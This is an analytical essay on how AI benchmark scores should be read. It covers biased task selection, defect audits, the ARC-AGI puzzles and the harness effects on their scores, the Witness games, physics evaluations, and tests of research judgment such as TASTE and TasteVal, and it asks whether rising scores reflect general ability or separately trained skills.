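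Selecting tasks that several models fail in repeated runs reduces the role of luck, but it also raises the share of defective tasks. If the system in the first example solves 98% of sound tasks and the makers keep only its failures, about half the tasks in their new benchmark will be defective. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warns that a filtered benchmark can also be unfairly hard for models that share their initial training with the model used to filter it. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) adds that filtering can remove whole skills that the benchmark is meant to cover if the filter model has already mastered them.

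A mild filter can leave the ranking of models almost unchanged. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, started with 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for unfairness, they repeated the selection with six models at a time and tested the one left out. Scores were 8 to 16 percentage points lower than on the full set, but only two models swapped places, and they were less than a point apart both times. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not one of the seven, scored 72% on the full set and 59% on the selected questions, a drop within the same range.

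The seven models originally scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the final benchmark. Within six weeks, newer models had scored above 74.6%, and the best of the 108 models on the public leaderboard now scores 91.6%. Selection had made the questions harder for the original models but did not prevent later models from scoring higher.

To compare the single-scale and separate-dimension accounts fairly, researchers would choose tasks from a defined body of work before seeing how any model did. They would include easy tasks, so that the scale has a lower end, and have qualified people confirm that each task can be solved. Reviewers would check solved and failed tasks at the same rate, without knowing which were which. If filtering is unavoidable, researchers should test models that were not used for it and publish the discarded tasks.

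### What is left

The share of failures that survives an audit varies widely:

| Failures audited | Number | No defect found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 | 56 (41%) |
| SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI | 40 | 26 (65%) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 125 | 78 (62%), plus 21 unresolved |
| Physics from public sources | 152 | 4 (3%) |
| Choice items that every generative model failed | 27 | 0 |

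Sound failures therefore exist, particularly among tasks that agents carry out on a computer, and defects can't explain everything that AI systems still fail.

In physics, few questions remain unsolved, even among those that experts wrote for benchmarks. After corrections to these benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47% to 79% on the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam and from 61% to 87% on a benchmark of condensed matter theory. On CritPt, a set of research-level problems, it scored 32% before the audit and 88% on the 54 problems that remained afterward. The model already scored 83% before the experts repaired any problems, so most of the increase from 32% to 88% came from better grading and reference answers.

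Some of the other gains may be overstated. On Humanity's Last Exam, Ansari and colleagues reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed, so flawed questions that it passed could remain. The number of questions fell from 202 to 116. If the model had failed all 86 dropped questions, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82%.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed all four attempts on only 26 of the 462 questions that remained across the six physics benchmarks. Many of its errors are on questions it sometimes gets right, and on the single-scale account it should master these next. The 26 could share a missing ability, but they could equally be the hardest questions on one scale.

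None of these audits shows that the remaining sound tasks require the same missing ability. Most were designed to find defects, and the coding study, which did look for patterns, found several kinds of failure. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues propose an experiment that could provide better evidence. Researchers would keep the task, model and harness fixed and add hints in a planned order until the agent succeeds. If one small fact is enough, the task probably lacked necessary information. If many sound tasks become solvable only after the same kind of extensive help, that would suggest that the agent lacks an ability they all require.

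## The ARC-AGI puzzles, from near zero to near complete

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that tests of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a system can become superhuman at one task with enough practice, as Go programs had, and still be unable to learn another. He published the puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1 to measure this efficiency. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which now runs the tests, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

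This is a version of the separate-dimension account in which the separate ability is learning unfamiliar things. In its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation argues that reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know a lot about it and can check their answers exactly, and that human reasoning has neither limit. AI systems have nevertheless gone from near zero to near full marks on all three versions of the puzzles.

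### Three versions

| Version | Launched | What the solver does | Typical human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid | 30 seconds |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with rules that take several steps | 5 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Plays a game without instructions, working out the rules and the goal | 8 minutes |

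The puzzles rely only on ideas nearly everyone shares, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, and some things pursue goals. They avoid letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". An ARC-AGI-3 game uses a 64-by-64 grid and has at least six levels. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, and nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help.

GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% four years later. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024). Before o3, models had improved at many other tasks but barely at these puzzles, as the separate-dimension account predicts. The foundation credits the jump to models that reason at length before answering, though o3 had also trained on the public puzzles. The foundation also credits this kind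 of reasoning with making coding agents useful, so what the earlier models lacked was not specific to the puzzles.

Both older versions are now close to solved. AnotherWrapper (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports a score of 90.4% for Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-2. The Policy Lab's Fluid Intelligence axis is partly defined by these two sets, so it has little room left to separate new models.

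### Keeping the test puzzles private

A test of learning fails if the system has already seen the answers, so each version has *holdout puzzles*, which the foundation keeps private. Keeping them private wasn't enough for the first two versions, because the private puzzles were too similar to the public ones. A developer can have a model generate millions of puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. The model then has little left to learn during the test.

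The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained only grids of numbers and didn't mention ARC-AGI. The model's reasoning still used green for 3 and magenta for 6, the same colors as in ARC-AGI. This suggests that ARC-AGI material was common in the training data, but not that the private puzzles had leaked.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games. The 25 public ones are easier and serve as a demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private. The foundation uses these to test commercial models, so they pass through the developers' servers and could leak, though the risk is small. The last 55 are for a competition in which teams submit systems that run offline. The private games use mostly different mechanics from the public ones, so practice on the public games should help less.

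### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public in San Francisco. It paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and received no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore means that several people solved each game, not that each person solved them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for 342 attempts at the public games. People finished the game in 145 of them, or 42%. All ten players of one game finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished another. The private games are harder than the public ones.

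Requiring two solvers is also a fairly low bar. If only one person in five can solve a game, a panel of ten will include at least two solvers about 62% of the time. These results don't support Alberto's claim, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, that humans reliably score above 90%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

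### Scoring by number of moves

Earlier versions counted correct answers. ARC-AGI-3 also measures how many moves a solver needs, since exploring a game costs moves and a solver that learns quickly explores less. The score for a completed level is

score = (human moves / AI moves)²

and an unfinished level scores zero. If the human baseline is 10 moves, an AI system that takes 20 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. To save money, the foundation now stops official runs at five times the human number, so the system that needed 100 moves would get nothing. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count.

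Later levels carry more weight. In a game scored on five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the total and the last a third. A system that completes only the first three levels scores 40% if it matches human efficiency and 10% if it takes twice as many moves as a human. A system can therefore score low even after completing most of a game's levels.

At launch, the human baseline was the second-best player on each level, but in some games one lucky early choice could decide who that was. By April 2026, the foundation had switched to the median among players who completed the level. It also let an AI system score up to 115% on a level, so that efficient play there could offset a weaker level elsewhere in the game. If the second-best player took 40 moves and the median player took 50, a system that took 50 would have scored 64% under the old rule and would score 100% under the new one.

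ARC Prize estimates that the new rule raises scores by about half a percentage point on average, which is negligible compared with the latest scores but as large as the first ones. Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% in The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, published at the launch, and 0.50% in ARC Prize's April report. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The new rule can only raise the score of a given run, so something else must have changed too.

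### The scores of 2026

The table gives ARC Prize's own results. Its standard harness is minimal and is the same for every company's models. The provider's harness uses the developer's own features for managing a model's memory.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Four leading models | 0.1% to 0.5% | |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | |
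| By July | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Low first scores were expected, since the foundation designs each version around what current AI can't do. The speed of the rise was unexpected and has at least three possible explanations. General progress may have reached a stage where scores climb quickly, developers may have trained a separate skill, or the standard harness may have lowered the early models' scores because it didn't provide memory.

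### How the early models failed

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* covers 160 replays of the two models. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models noticed what a move did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 saw by its sixth move that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never realized that it should use them to copy a pattern on the screen. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, much as models gave the standard answers to riddles after researchers had removed the trick.

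Some successes were accidental. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of another game in 37 moves even though it had wrongly inferred that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, but the model kept using the wrong one and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often listed the right idea among many others but didn't settle on it, and kept revisiting what kind of game it was playing.

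These look like failures to learn, as Chollet's theory predicts, but they may also be failures of memory. A player that repeatedly returns to the question of what kind of game this is may have worked out the answer earlier and forgotten it.

### Memory and the harness

OpenAI made that argument in July. It found that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept the model's past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

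OpenAI reran the games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retained the model's reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarized the conversation when it grew too long. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

The Decoder reported OpenAI's 38.3% as beating Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI had used the easier public games. With the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 13.3% on those games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the same ratio held with the new settings, 38.3% would correspond to about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's score.

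The foundation had kept custom harnesses off its official leaderboard because a harness can contain the designer's own solutions. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. Opus 4.6's score with this harness rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one other game, but stayed at 0% on another. Chollet distinguished such harnesses from general settings that a company offers to every customer. He saw "a potential parity issue" in using different settings for different companies, but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of score.

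Astra's results suggest that memory matters a great deal. With the provider's harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting, even with reasoning turned off. With the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the lowest. It did better with reasoning off (35.2%) than at the lowest setting, probably because it then works through the game in its visible reply instead of in private reasoning, and the standard harness lets it keep that reply.

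Older models also score much higher with better records of their moves. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reported 99.95% for Opus 5 in a harness that logs every move for the model to consult. The company ran this test itself, so the result isn't directly comparable with the official score of 30.2%.

People in the tests could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning makes the comparison uneven. But the people could not run code, which some harnesses allow. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to succeed with the standard harness by deciding for itself what to write down.

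But the harness can't explain most of the rise. With ARC Prize's standard harness alone, OpenAI's models went from 0.43% to 62.7% in about five months. Memory was also not enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 38.3% on the easier games, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder ones with the same kind of settings. And forgetting doesn't explain Opus 4.7's false assumption about teleporting, which the model kept when it should have dropped it.

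### Fewer moves than people

With the provider's harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even on games they could solve. The move count was the part of the test closest to Chollet's definition. ARC Prize now describes an almost binary pattern, in which a leading model that understands a game plays it about as efficiently as people do.

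The human median covers only players who completed the level, so Astra outperformed people who had succeeded. Astra's notes may help explain how. In each game, it used its own shorthand to record where objects were, what each control did and the order of moves it planned.

Counting moves leaves out both the money spent and what a solver learned beforehand. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or roughly $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game they attempted, plus the bonus. A model may already have learned from many similar games.

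### A steep curve

The scores can make progress look more sudden than it was. On the logistic scale that item response models use, the rise from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is about 3.0 units, and so is the rise from there to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%. The conversion is rough, because an ARC-AGI-3 score combines success with efficiency. In July, when the record was 7.8%, Alberto extrapolated the trend and projected that the benchmark would be solved by the end of the year. That was nearly right for the standard harness and right for the provider's harness.

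A steep curve would fit the single-scale account if general ability had risen just as fast. But The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports evidence against this, as Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced. Astra improved on some other tests, including one of factual reliability, and real gains may not show up in an index. Still, a forecaster who followed that index would have had no reason to expect a leap on ARC-AGI-3 in September.

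### A trained skill

ARC-AGI-3 became public in March, so developers could have trained later models on similar games. The Decoder raises this possibility for Opus 5, but Anthropic hasn't explained the model's gains. ARC Prize tries to account for such training but can't see what data a company uses.

Systems built specifically for the puzzles have reached high scores. In the December competition, the winning team reached 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% a year earlier to 91.25%. *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), the ARC-AGI-2 winners' press release, adds that their system used open-source AI without internet access. Faisal also mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. A model that small has little general ability, so a good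 score doesn't require much.

The best check on targeted training is a similar test that developers have had less reason to practice for. Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Witness*, describe games in which the player draws a path across a grid and has to discover hidden rules about which paths are valid. They tested 18 models on 17 private games, using nearly the same scoring formula as ARC-AGI-3. Each game has 20 levels, the first five of which introduce the rules:

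| Model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first 5 levels | Witness, all 20 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | 22.8 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | 23.0 | 3.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20 | 36.4 | 8.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 27.6 | 11.3 |

Models that improved greatly on ARC-AGI-3 improved little on the first five levels of Witness, where discovering the rules matters most. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the improvement is 3.3 units on the logistic scale for ARC-AGI-3 and 0.4 for these Witness levels. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, it is 3.0 for ARC-AGI-3 and 0.2 for Witness. The three strongest models rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

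Over all 20 levels, however, the five models rank in the same order as on ARC-AGI-3, with gains about half as large. The later levels depend more on planning with rules the player already knows. The newer models may therefore have improved at planning in general, but at discovering rules mainly in games like those in ARC-AGI-3.

Part of the contrast comes from the harness. Witness normally gives models a clear text version of the board and a memory for their hypotheses. When Ning and colleagues replaced the text with a raw grid like ARC-AGI-3's, Opus 4.8 fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Opus 5 stayed at about 30. In a minimal harness without the memory, Opus 4.8 scored 3.3 and Opus 5 scored 11.3. Opus 5 is evidently much better than Opus 4.8 at reading raw grids, which helps on ARC-AGI-3 but hardly matters in the usual Witness setup. Practice with that format could explain this, but so could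 better perception in general.

An earlier round of Witness results had started a dispute in July. Opus 5 stated the rules of one conventional puzzle before its first move, yet did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought this was consistent with the model having been trained on games of the same genre. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak game could be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite being far behind overall. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had also improved outside ARC-AGI-3, though by much less.

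Ning and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the one that Lue Chee Lip and colleagues proposed for unsolved coding tasks. When Ning's team gave Opus 5 the written rules of eight public games, its score rose from 59.9 to 97.8. General advice of the same length raised the score only to 63.6. Discovering the rules was therefore the main obstacle for Opus 5. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, improved only from 8.0 to 10.1 with the rules, so it had trouble applying them as well as discovering them.

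A skill that developers train can still be general. The researchers trained the Qwen model on 22 other games with hidden rules, and its score on the private games rose from 2.1 to 5.4. It also gained an average of 4.1 percentage points across four outside tests of rule discovery, such as breaking invented ciphers and choosing physics experiments. An even smaller model didn't improve. The experiment suggests that practice at discovering rules carries over modestly to unfamiliar rules, though the outside tests all measured a related skill.

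The evidence suggests that developers improved a particular skill faster than general ability, and that the harness made the early models look worse than they were. General progress probably contributed, since the Witness scores rose too. The skill was separate enough that a general index didn't predict its rise, but developers needed only about six months to add it.

### ARC Prize's own interpretation

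ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress toward generalization but not proof of AGI. It had said beforehand that a perfect score wouldn't be proof. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same effect. Real-world work is more complicated and often has no agreed end point. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's review of the previous year, had concluded that AI reasoning was still limited by what models already knew. The Witness results are compatible with a weaker form of that view, in which models can learn unfamiliar rules but learn them much better in familiar kinds of games.

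The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether AI systems can invent new ideas rather than apply known ones. If the first scores are near zero again, they will be a poor guide to how soon AI systems will score well. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 took more than four years to rise from 0% to 75.7%, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to 62.7% in less than six months.

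## What happened to other tasks that were once unsolved

ARC Prize designs its puzzles around what current AI systems can't do, so the puzzles' history may not be typical. The most direct way to test the two accounts on other tasks is to list the ones that every system fails as of a given date, predict the order in which later systems will solve them, and compare the prediction with what happens.

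### Predicting the order in advance

For this forward test, researchers would start with a response matrix that stops at the chosen date. Experts would check that each task no system had solved is sound, and the researchers would rank those tasks from easiest to hardest. Because no system solved them, the matrix can't provide a finite difficulty for these tasks, so the ranking has to use other information from before the date, such as human completion times, ratings of what each task demands, or how far the failed attempts got. The researchers would then publish the ranking, keep the tasks private, and run each new model in the same harness.

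Suppose researchers rank five tasks from easiest to hardest as A, B, C, D, E. Over the next year, models solve A, then C, then B, then E, and D is still unsolved. If we count D as last, eight of the ten pairs of tasks are in the predicted order, while a random ranking would get five right on average. The swap of B and C could be noise. D deserves a closer look, because models solved E, which the researchers had ranked as harder.

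If the single-scale account is right and the ranking is accurate, models will rarely skip a task on the way to harder ones, and they will soon solve any they do skip. If the separate-dimension account is right, tasks that share a requirement could stay unsolved while models solve others ranked much harder. Models would also skip tasks if the ranking were poor, but those tasks would be less likely to share a requirement.

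Researchers could run this test on old data by choosing a cutoff date, such as the end of 2024, and hiding all later results. Paquin and Jain, and Huang and colleagues, also hid results, but from the same AI models whose other results they used to fit their statistical models. They therefore tested whether a statistical model could fill gaps rather than forecast. Meng and colleagues came closer by using newer AI models' results on easier programming problems to predict those models' results on hard ones. But their method compares groups of problems and needs results from the newer models.

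The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Bengio, Clare and colleagues and published in February, lists tasks AI systems struggled with, including counting objects in an image, reasoning about physical space, and recovering from basic errors in long workflows. The list can't be scored as a forecast because it has no order and no threshold for success. Overall benchmark scores from different dates show which gaps closed, though they are weaker evidence than a forward test.

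### Scores that rose quickly

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients paid for, with performance measured by how often the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, a gain of about 3.3 units on the logistic scale in 13 months.

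The gain varied across leading models. In Anthropic's results, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%, half of Fable 5.2's score. Anthropic makes both Opus and Fable, so the difference isn't explained by developer alone.

Physicists built TheoPhysEval from 50 unpublished research problems with checkable answers. According to the abstract quoted in Tabarrok's *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (2026), a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that in preliminary results from September, the best models solved about 60% of the problems. Once the set was complete, the physicists first scored GPT-6 Astra at nearly 90%. When they asked it to compare its answers with theirs, it found subtle errors in theirs, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

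The model improved less than the rise from 60% to 98% suggests, because the last part of that increase came from correcting the answer key and the September figure was measured before the set was complete. The Russian-language report *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026) lists other models' totals: 46 for Claude Opus 5.5, 34 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 21 for GLM 5.3. Every model failed the one remaining problem, which asked for the differential equation behind a given curve. Its wording was ambiguous, so it may be defective rather than very hard.

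A third case is a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute built as its hardest hacking test. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. The institute had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, so even expert forecasts about unsolved tasks can be far off. But a single task isn't enough to tell whether models solve tasks in a predictable order.

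These cases fit a wider pattern. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed tests on which AI systems overtook human experts, and found that the systems often went from scoring well below the experts to matching or beating them within one or two years. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, experts scored 65%. The best model scored 39% in late 2023 and about 88% roughly a year later. But the one-to-two-year figure covers only tests that AI systems did overtake, so tests on which they stalled can't lengthen it.

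### What a rise can't explain

A rising score shows that a gap closed, but not whether general ability or targeted training closed it. The Remote Labor Index measures work that people pay for, so developers have a commercial reason to train models on similar projects. Fable 5.2 could have earned the same score through greater general ability, a possibility Epoch AI calls "deep", or through Anthropic's concentration on freelance work, which Epoch AI calls "contingent".

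Keeping a task private rules out only the explanation that models memorized its answers. Models could not have memorized the answers to unpublished physics problems, and turning off internet access barely changed their accuracy. The physicists think the models had absorbed much of the literature and could reproduce the formulas they needed. Developers may also have trained them on thousands of other calculations with checkable answers. Similarly, a model tested on the simulated network may have practiced on other networks.

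To separate the explanations, researchers need a related task that developers have had little reason to train for, like the one Ning and colleagues used for ARC-AGI-3. They could also compare developers. If one developer's models improve long before those of equally capable rivals, the improvement is probably due more to that developer's priorities than to general progress.

In physics, it may be difficult to find harder well-defined calculations to test AI on. The professor who started TheoPhysEval doesn't plan another set because the contributors had already submitted the hardest ones they could, according to unwire.hk. Open research questions remain, but they have no answer key. If other fields also run out of harder well-defined problems, unsolved tasks will increasingly be hard to score.

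### Judging research proposals

Choosing a good research project is one of those tasks. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. The other 18 were statistically indistinguishable from guessing, which would give 50%. *TASTE* estimates that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

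The models had come out between October 2025 and August 2026, while scores on many other tests rose quickly. In November, Sarah Wang tested three newer models. Two scored near chance and one below it. The separate-dimension account predicts this kind of record, but the test is small and its labels are noisy.

The set has only 92 pairs of proposals, so a model that guessed would usually score from 40% to 60%. If 19 models guessed independently, the best would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's result may be more than luck, because its score rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the highest setting. Its score rose similarly when the model rated one proposal at a time. But both comparisons used the same small set, which draws on only 50 proposals, some in as many as ten pairs.

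With so few pairs, real progress can also go unnoticed. Two models' scores must differ by about 14 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A model whose true accuracy was 60% could easily score no better than an older model that guessed.

Noise in the labels also hides some progress. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and all researchers are equally likely to recognize it. For two of them to agree 77% of the time, each has to be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would therefore score only about 87%, and if a model's true accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, its score would rise from 50% to 65%.

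Even this may be too generous, because some pairs may have no right answer. The ten researchers who supplied the labels agreed only 53% of the time when they first rated proposals for the same prompt. Agreement rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only judgments made with strong confidence. It rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a large difference in ratings. Some of the original disagreements came from misreading a proposal, but 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success.

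The setup may have made the task harder for models in particular. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals and helped select the best ones over several rounds. If it removed the proposals that a model could recognize as weak, the remaining differences would be the ones hardest for models to detect. A commenter on the announcement of *TASTE* also pointed out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that Fable 5 used few tokens and seemed to have no web search.

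At least one cause of failure looks easy to fix. Each proposal answered a question, and models gave too much weight to how well it did so, although their instructions advised against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. That gain is only about three pairs, but it suggests that some failures come from models misinterpreting what the researchers wanted.

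### Choosing experiments

A different test of research judgment gave nearly the opposite result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. Each model decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each run had 40 hours on one AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best expert result on each problem served as the baseline.

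The main measure is how much computing a model needs to match the expert. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the model's *compute multiplier* is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, at 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. GPT-4, from 2023, had 0.03.

| Measure | Doubling before December 2025 | Doubling since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute multiplier | every 14 months | every 3 months |
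| Final score relative to the expert | every 14.6 months | every 14.6 months |
| Compute multiplier, by points on the Epoch Capabilities Index | every 15.7 points | every 4.6 points |

The same runs thus show rapid acceleration on one measure and none on another. A small gain in final score can mean a large gain in efficiency because extra computing usually brings diminishing returns. Suppose the expert finishes with a score of 1 and each doubling of computing adds 0.1. A model that is 0.12 ahead throughout finishes at 1.12, only 12% better, but it reaches the expert's final score with less than half the computing, for a multiplier of 2.3.

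The last row of the table concerns whether general progress carried over. A model's score on Epoch AI's general index predicted its compute multiplier well both before and after the break in the trend, but the same gain on the index came with over three times as many doublings afterward. A forecast based on the relationship before December 2025 would have been correct about the direction of change but would have greatly underestimated its size. Jaffe and Sherburn think developers may not yet be training directly for this skill, so the gains may be a byproduct of general progress.

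In TasteVal, a model works on a problem someone else has chosen and can correct its course because it sees a score after each experiment. In TASTE, it has to judge a whole project from a written plan, with no results to learn from. The difference in trends could mean that the two tests measure separate abilities. But it may also partly reflect how well each test can detect progress, since TasteVal has an objective measure of success, while TASTE measures agreement with a few people.

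To test how much the clear feedback mattered, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the scoring program and the data for checking progress from four of the problems. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057. The newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one with feedback and more than nine times as efficient without it. As with METR's messier tasks, losing feedback made the work harder by a similar proportion for both models but didn't stop progress. The sizes of the drops are very uncertain because they come from only four problems. Both models also built their own tests in almost every run, which they couldn't do in TASTE.

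In TasteVal, no model produced a submission with a major component that was new to the research literature, according to a language model that classified 540 final submissions by originality. None of the human experts' submissions had one either, so the result doesn't necessarily show that AI lacks an ability humans have. The experts may have been just as limited by 40 hours of computing, or the problems may have rewarded careful combinations of known methods more than invention.

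### Low scores and flat scores

The best models solved under 2% of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, when it came out in 2024. Scores on the Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 started similarly low and later rose steeply. A low first score is consistent with a task being either a harder version of solved tasks or a different kind of task.

The accounts make different predictions about what happens next. In this example, a model initially has a 2% chance on each task. On the single scale, it is 3.9 units short of the tasks' difficulty. In the other case, its general ability gives it a 50% chance of meeting the general demands, but a second ability caps its success at 4%. Only general ability then improves:

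| Gain in general ability | Single scale | Second ability stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 2 units | 13% | 3.5% |
| 4 units | 53% | 3.9% |
| 6 units | 89% | 4% |

The last two rows can distinguish the accounts, but the first can't. A flat score is stronger evidence for a separate ability than a low score is, because the single-scale account predicts that the score will rise with general ability. To use a flat score as evidence, researchers need to know that models improved on other tasks in the meantime, that the test could have detected a rise, and that the unsolved tasks are sound.

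A flat score near zero is less informative than a flat score higher up. If a model with a 0.01% chance of solving a hard task gained four units of general ability, its chance would still be only 0.5%, and a small test would probably show no progress. But if a score stays at 30% while general ability rises by the same amount, a single scale can't easily explain it. TASTE resembles the case near zero because guessing gives 50%. A model that scores 50% has shown no skill, and researchers can't tell whether models are getting closer to acquiring any.

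For several other weaknesses, the evidence is a low result from one date. Margondai and colleagues cite the 2026 AI Index, an annual review from Stanford, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Without comparable figures from earlier years, that number doesn't show whether robots are improving. Even a success rate that stayed flat for years would be hard to interpret, because a robot can fail for reasons unrelated to language models' abilities, such as a weak grip.

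Open-ended research is similar. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a team based at Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped their most ambitious goals within the first day and left more than half of the budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the new papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two failures from one period can't show whether newer agents are getting closer to success.

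In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models write research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the field but were far behind on concrete approaches. The test could become a good measure of progress because researchers can repeat it every year with new publications. But it rewards resemblance to what researchers did, so a model with better ideas could score badly.

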